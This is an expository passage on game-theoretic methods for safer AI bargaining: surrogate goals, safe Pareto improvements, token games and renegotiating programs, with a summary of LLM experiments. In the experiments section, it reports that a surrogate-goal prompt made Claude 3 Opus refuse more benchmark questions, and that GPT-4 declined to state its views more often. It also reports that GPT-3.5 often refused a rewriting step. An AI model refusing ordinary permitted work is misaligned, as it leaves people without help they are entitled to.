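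It is hard to see how agents could coordinate on such a scheme, since the choice of surrogate goals is arbitrary. Agents may also have reasons to depart from it: a rare surrogate goal might attract fewer threats, or a popular one might have enough powerful supporters to get threats against it banned. Baumann offers no solution and says finding one would require a better understanding of threats among many agents.

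### Tests with language models

The first experiments with surrogate goals come from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money just as they would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

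The models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore had to write instructions that produced more varied and sensible behaviour before they could test anything. They then compared four methods:

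- Simple prompt: the model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5, using about two thirds of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing.
- Three steps: the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
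- Three steps with a trained translator: the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three-step method uses separate conversations so that the model making the decision never sees the surrogate threat. A model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may realise that no real harm will follow, and refuse more often. If the first two steps work perfectly, the response to the surrogate threat must match the response to the ordinary threat.

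Oesterheld and colleagues sampled each model 20 times per scenario. For each scenario, they took the difference between how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with the method and how often it gave in to the ordinary threat without it. They squared these differences and averaged them over scenarios to get the error, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to test whether the models would start protecting money in general.

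| Method | Match on surrogate threats | Change in behaviour without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9% |
| Three steps | close second | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | much worse | a bit over 5% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | much worse | over 10% |

The ranking on surrogate threats was the same for all the models, though GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step method did not measurably change responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them noticeably.

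The simple prompt also had the worst side effects on other tasks. It made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. The prompt didn't lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability. The researchers favour the three-step method overall because it passes scenarios without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged.

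These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from their error rates. The task was also simple. Every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. A real target might respond to a threat of negative advertising by running a positive campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A threat might also involve third parties who would not be involved in its surrogate.

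The experiments didn't test credibility, because no threatener took part. The scenarios already contained a surrogate threat, so we don't know whether a real opponent would choose to make one. An opponent sees only a three-step system's answers, and can't tell from them whether the extra steps are running or whether the owner will switch them off when the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a surrogate goal must be credible to work, and suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats compared with ordinary ones.

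## Safe Pareto improvements that leave the bargaining dispute unsettled

Surrogate goals can make failed talks less harmful without settling what the parties should agree on. This matters because the parties may not even share a rule for choosing an agreement. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In one of their games, two players each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. The utilitarian solution is for both to choose B, which gives the highest total, and the egalitarian solution is for both to choose S, which gives equal payoffs. The Nash solution is a coin toss between these two outcomes, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5). If one company trains its negotiating system to maximise the total and another trains its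 system to equalise the gains, the first plays B, the second plays S, and both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues found that standard methods for teaching artificial agents to cooperate fail in games like this when the agents learn separately. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated much more often. But if an agent accepts any reasonable rule, an opponent can exploit it by insisting on the rule that suits the opponent best.

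Parties may also disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the game of Chicken, each party either dares or swerves. If both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would avoid a crash and give each party 3 on average. But a party that expects the other to swerve anyway expects to get 5 by daring, so it will refuse the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that both parties may hold this belief, and that each has a reason to claim it does even if it doesn't.

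### Improving every outcome at once

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off however the parties would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea. The usual recipe has three steps:

1. Remove each action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Repeat this until no such dominated actions are left.
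2. Build a new game with the same strategic structure. Each remaining action has a counterpart in the new game, and each player's payoff v becomes mv + b, with m positive and the same m and b for all of that player's outcomes.
3. Check that every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone, by their original goals, as the outcome it replaces.

Because mv + b expresses the same preferences as v, the players have the same reasons for each choice as before. If this leads them to make the same choices, everyone ends up at least as well off as before, and nobody has to predict those choices to know this.

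In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, because a country with an army can invade one without. So both commissions will raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

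The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and reward the commissions as if conflicting demands without armies were as bad as a war.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, adopted goals | Without armies, original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| country 1 only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| country 2 only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

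The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so their demands clash one time in sixteen. Replacing war with a harmless clash raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues note in the paper on their tests with language models that a surrogate goal is a special case of this method.

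Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can form a Nash equilibrium, provided each party's default result is no worse than what the other side could force on it.

Sometimes a change by one principal is enough. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and must each choose one of two projects. Robot 1 can use the resource honestly or steal from it, and robot 2 can control access tightly or leave it free. By default, robot 1 steals and robot 2 controls access. Robot 1's owner can forbid stealing and give the robot the same payoffs for each pair of projects as stealing would have given it. Robot 2's best choice is then to leave access free. Both owners gain under every combination of projects. For example, if both robots would have worked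 on project 1, the owners' payoffs rise from (2, 4) to (3, 5).

This method works only in some games. The principals can give their delegates any utility functions, but the principals' own payoffs must still come from an outcome of the original game. They therefore need a block of outcomes with as many actions for each party as the reduced game, in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone as the one it replaces. The four outcomes without armies form such a block. Plain Chicken has no spare actions, so it has no such block. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

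### Chicken with a token game

Sauerberg and Oesterheld change the consequences of the players' choices and leave their goals as they are. In their version of Chicken, party 2 has a third action, conceding, which gives party 1 a payoff of 8 and party 2 a payoff of 0, whatever party 1 does. Party 2 would never concede by default, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces the largest total payoff in the game, and a binding agreement can require party 1 to share it.

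The parties play a token game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect of their own, but the parties have already committed to real actions and payments for each combination of words.

| Who writes "dare" | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the parties then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | both really dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
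| party 1 only | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | party 2 concedes and party 1 pays it 3 |
| party 2 only | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | party 2 concedes and party 1 pays it 5 |
| neither | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | party 2 concedes and party 1 pays it 4 |

Each payoff v is now 0.5v + 2.5. A party that was sure of getting 5 still expects 5, so it has no reason to object. If both parties were sure of getting 5 and both dare, each loses 2 instead of 9.

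The deal keeps some risk of a crash because conflict has to stay bad enough to preserve the original incentives. If the parties instead agreed on (4, 4) whenever both wrote "dare", daring would be better than swerving whatever the other did. A party that had expected its opponent to swerve could no longer rely on that, so it might reject the deal.

The largest total, 8, also limits the improvement. If both parties' payoffs change in the same way, the daring and swerving parties together get 6m + 2b, which can't exceed 8. Since the daring party must still get at least 5, m can't be below one half. Without the option to concede, the largest total would be 6, so m would have to be 1 and there would be no improvement.

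Changing the delegates' utility functions would not help in this version of Chicken either. Any use of conceding gives party 2 a payoff of 0, less than it gets from every original outcome except the crash. Without payments, a token game could raise only party 2's payoffs, and only if party 1 also committed to destroy some of its own utility when both wrote "dare".

### Do players treat the two games alike?

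All of this assumes that removing dominated actions doesn't affect play and that players choose corresponding actions in games with the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer defend these assumptions with a thought experiment rather than empirical evidence. They imagine delegates who each own a book with one page for every possible game structure. Each delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its advice. These delegates satisfy both assumptions, so the assumptions are consistent with each other, but this doesn't show that real negotiators behave this way.

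Names and settings can affect what people choose, even when the payoffs have the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This answers the objection, but it means that fewer real disputes have the same structure. For example, the winner of an actual game of Chicken may be admired because the danger is real, while nobody would be admired for writing "dare" on paper.

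The assumption about dominated actions can also fail if the delegates can make further commitments or meet repeatedly. People who expect to meet again may well cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation is dominated in a single round.

The assumption about structure resembles Nash's axiom that utility units don't matter. In the experiment with virtual hens, people mostly equalised their earnings, which gives some reason to doubt it. People who compare gains this way might also react to an improvement that raises only one party's payoffs.

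Even selfish players may behave differently in the token game if the payoffs are money rather than utilities. Suppose each party in Chicken has utility √(v + 9) for a money payoff of v. In the equilibrium where both parties behave alike, each dares about 8% of the time in the original game and about 14% of the time in the token game, because the milder crash makes daring more attractive. Both parties still do better on average in this equilibrium, but the improvement is no longer guaranteed for every outcome. To preserve that guarantee, the designer of the token game must know the curvature of each party's utility function, which the parties may misreport.

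### Burning utility, payments and outside bettors

Whether an improvement exists depends mainly on the outcomes that are already efficient, because the new game must leave their payoffs unchanged. But when m is not 1, the formula mv + b leaves only one payoff unchanged and moves the payoffs above and below it in opposite directions. If the unchanged payoff lies in the middle of a party's range, any change would make that party worse off in some outcomes. An improvement is possible only if the unchanged payoff is at one end of the range.

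Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this reasoning to work out when several kinds of commitment produce safe Pareto improvements. One is a commitment to burn utility, which can help when the only way to raise one party's payoff also raises the other's too far and so disturbs the structure of the game. In one of their examples, party 1's payoff should rise from 4 to 5 while party 2's stays at 0, but no outcome or lottery in the game gives exactly those payoffs. The parties can instead play an outcome worth (5, 5), after which party 2 destroys 5 units of its own payoff.

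In two-party games, a safe Pareto improvement with burning exists in two cases. In the first, no outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is efficient in the full game. In the second, exactly one surviving pair of payoffs is efficient, it gives at least one party its highest surviving payoff, and that party also has a lower surviving payoff. If a token game without burning can't produce an improvement, adding burning can benefit only one of the parties.

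Safe Pareto improvements exist much more often when the parties can pay each other, because their combined payoff then only has to stay within the game's largest total. An improvement exists if no surviving outcome reaches that total. If some surviving outcomes do reach it, an improvement exists only when some party gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the party's highest or lowest, and the party also has another possible payoff.

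Payments can therefore work even when no action is dominated. Suppose party 1 gets 6 instead of 5 in plain Chicken when it alone dares. The largest total payoff is then 7. The parties can change party 1's payoffs from −9, 1, 3 and 6 to −6, 2, 3.6 and 6, and leave party 2's unchanged. Party 2 gains nothing from this, so it may need some other reason to take part. The results also assume that the parties can pay any amount without loss, which is unrealistic if one of them is poor.

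In plain Chicken with the original payoffs, every outcome except the crash already has the largest total, 6, so payments between the parties don't help. But the parties can sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. They agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead of crashing, and each will pay 12 to whoever holds the security. This leaves each at −9, the same as in a crash.

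If an outsider expects each party to write "dare" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds, to the outsider. The parties split the price, so each gains a third in every outcome. If the outsider's estimate is right, the parties' expected total rises from 5.33 to 6, the highest possible in the game. More generally, if the outsider considers every surviving outcome possible, this scheme fails only when all surviving outcomes have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher total.

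The parties must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to raise the price by making a clash look more likely. The outside buyer must have no influence on the game, and the parties must not learn anything from the price before they play. Unlike the parties, the buyer needs to estimate probabilities and may lose money.

### How often random games allow an improvement

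Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all of these methods except the use of outside bettors on randomly generated two-player games. They generated 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For comparison, they also tested agreements on a single fixed outcome that is at least as good for both players as every surviving outcome.

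| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which both parties can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Fixed outcome with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New utility functions for delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| New utility functions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

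Token games with payments clearly work in the most games, but in most of those games only one party can gain. If both must gain, they work only slightly more often than new utility functions with payments. Real disputes also differ from games built from random numbers, so the percentages are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often any of them would work in practice.

Many games allow several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Choosing between them is a new bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. Payments make improvements more common, but they also give the parties more to disagree about. With token games and payments, the parties' favourite improvements conflict in 8.4% of all games, compared with 0.2% with new utility functions and no payments.

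### Promises that others can check afterwards

A delegate's new goals can be hard to verify, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose violation others can detect by watching the game. Courts or the threat of losing one's reputation could enforce these commitments. The original parties can also play the token game without delegates.

The paper's main example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free seaway. By default, each country claims only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by announcement. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10. Claiming the whole seaway is a dominated action, but if both countries do it, one with a navy and the other by announcement, their payoffs total 7. A public lottery over such outcomes can change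 every default payoff v to 0.6v + 2 without any payments. The default outcomes then become (3.2, 3.2), (5, 2), (2, 5) and (−4, −4). The paper gives −5.5 instead of −4 for the last pair, which doesn't fit its own formula. A lottery with equal chances of war and joint control gives the correct −4.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises never to take certain actions, a form of disarmament. Deciding whether such promises can produce an improvement is NP-complete, whereas there is a fast method for token games with lotteries. A stronger commitment requires each party to credibly reveal what it would have done by default. If all parties can do this, they can replace any inefficient outcome directly, so an improvement exists whenever some surviving outcome is inefficient. But a party's default choice may be as hard to verify as a delegate's goals.

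### Programs that renegotiate

An improvement on the default isn't necessarily the best choice for a party that can commit itself. The owner of robot 1 could order it to work honestly on project 2. Robot 2 would then do best to join that project, giving payoffs of (5, 3), the best honest outcome for robot 1's owner. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other party may be committed to resisting such pressure, or may want a reputation for doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the general problem a justification gap and suggests closing it with improvements that work for any default strategy.

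*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) takes this approach. Its players have probabilistic beliefs about each other and maximise expected utility. Each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and without a meeting both get nothing. If each assistant expects the other to give way, they may insist on different slots and fail to schedule a meeting.

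A renegotiating program contains a default program and adds these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out the improvement. Otherwise it follows its default.

In the example, both programs could propose the third slot whenever their defaults clash. If the proposals match, both players gain. If they don't, or if the other program doesn't renegotiate, the result is the same as without renegotiation. Adding renegotiation therefore never leaves a player worse off, provided it is certain that nobody will treat the player's program worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who is indifferent chooses to renegotiate.

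The players could still propose different improvements. To reduce this risk, each program can submit a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other's program, and a fixed rule then picks an efficient point from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each player. A player can safely accept such a fallback because it gives the opponent no more than they would get by conceding completely, so they have no reason to hold out for it.

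The guarantee's value depends on the game. In the division example, it adds nothing, because each party gets nothing both in its worst efficient outcome and if the talks fail. In the harm example, if the parties can only divide the 10 units, the guarantee replaces a breakdown at (−1, −4) with an outcome of at least (0, 0). DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players with certain beliefs may do no better than the guarantee, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

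The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may be too strong. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a party might bargain harder against anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without looking at the details of their program. It also reports that, in the version with sets of outcomes, opponents have little to lose by bargaining more aggressively because the program offers them its fallback anyway. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed it formally.

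As with surrogate goals, a party may demand more because it expects failed talks to do less damage. Requiring it to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement doesn't fully prevent this. For example, it might demand 60% in both cases when it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the counterpart would refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open whether the counterpart should accept an improvement on those terms.
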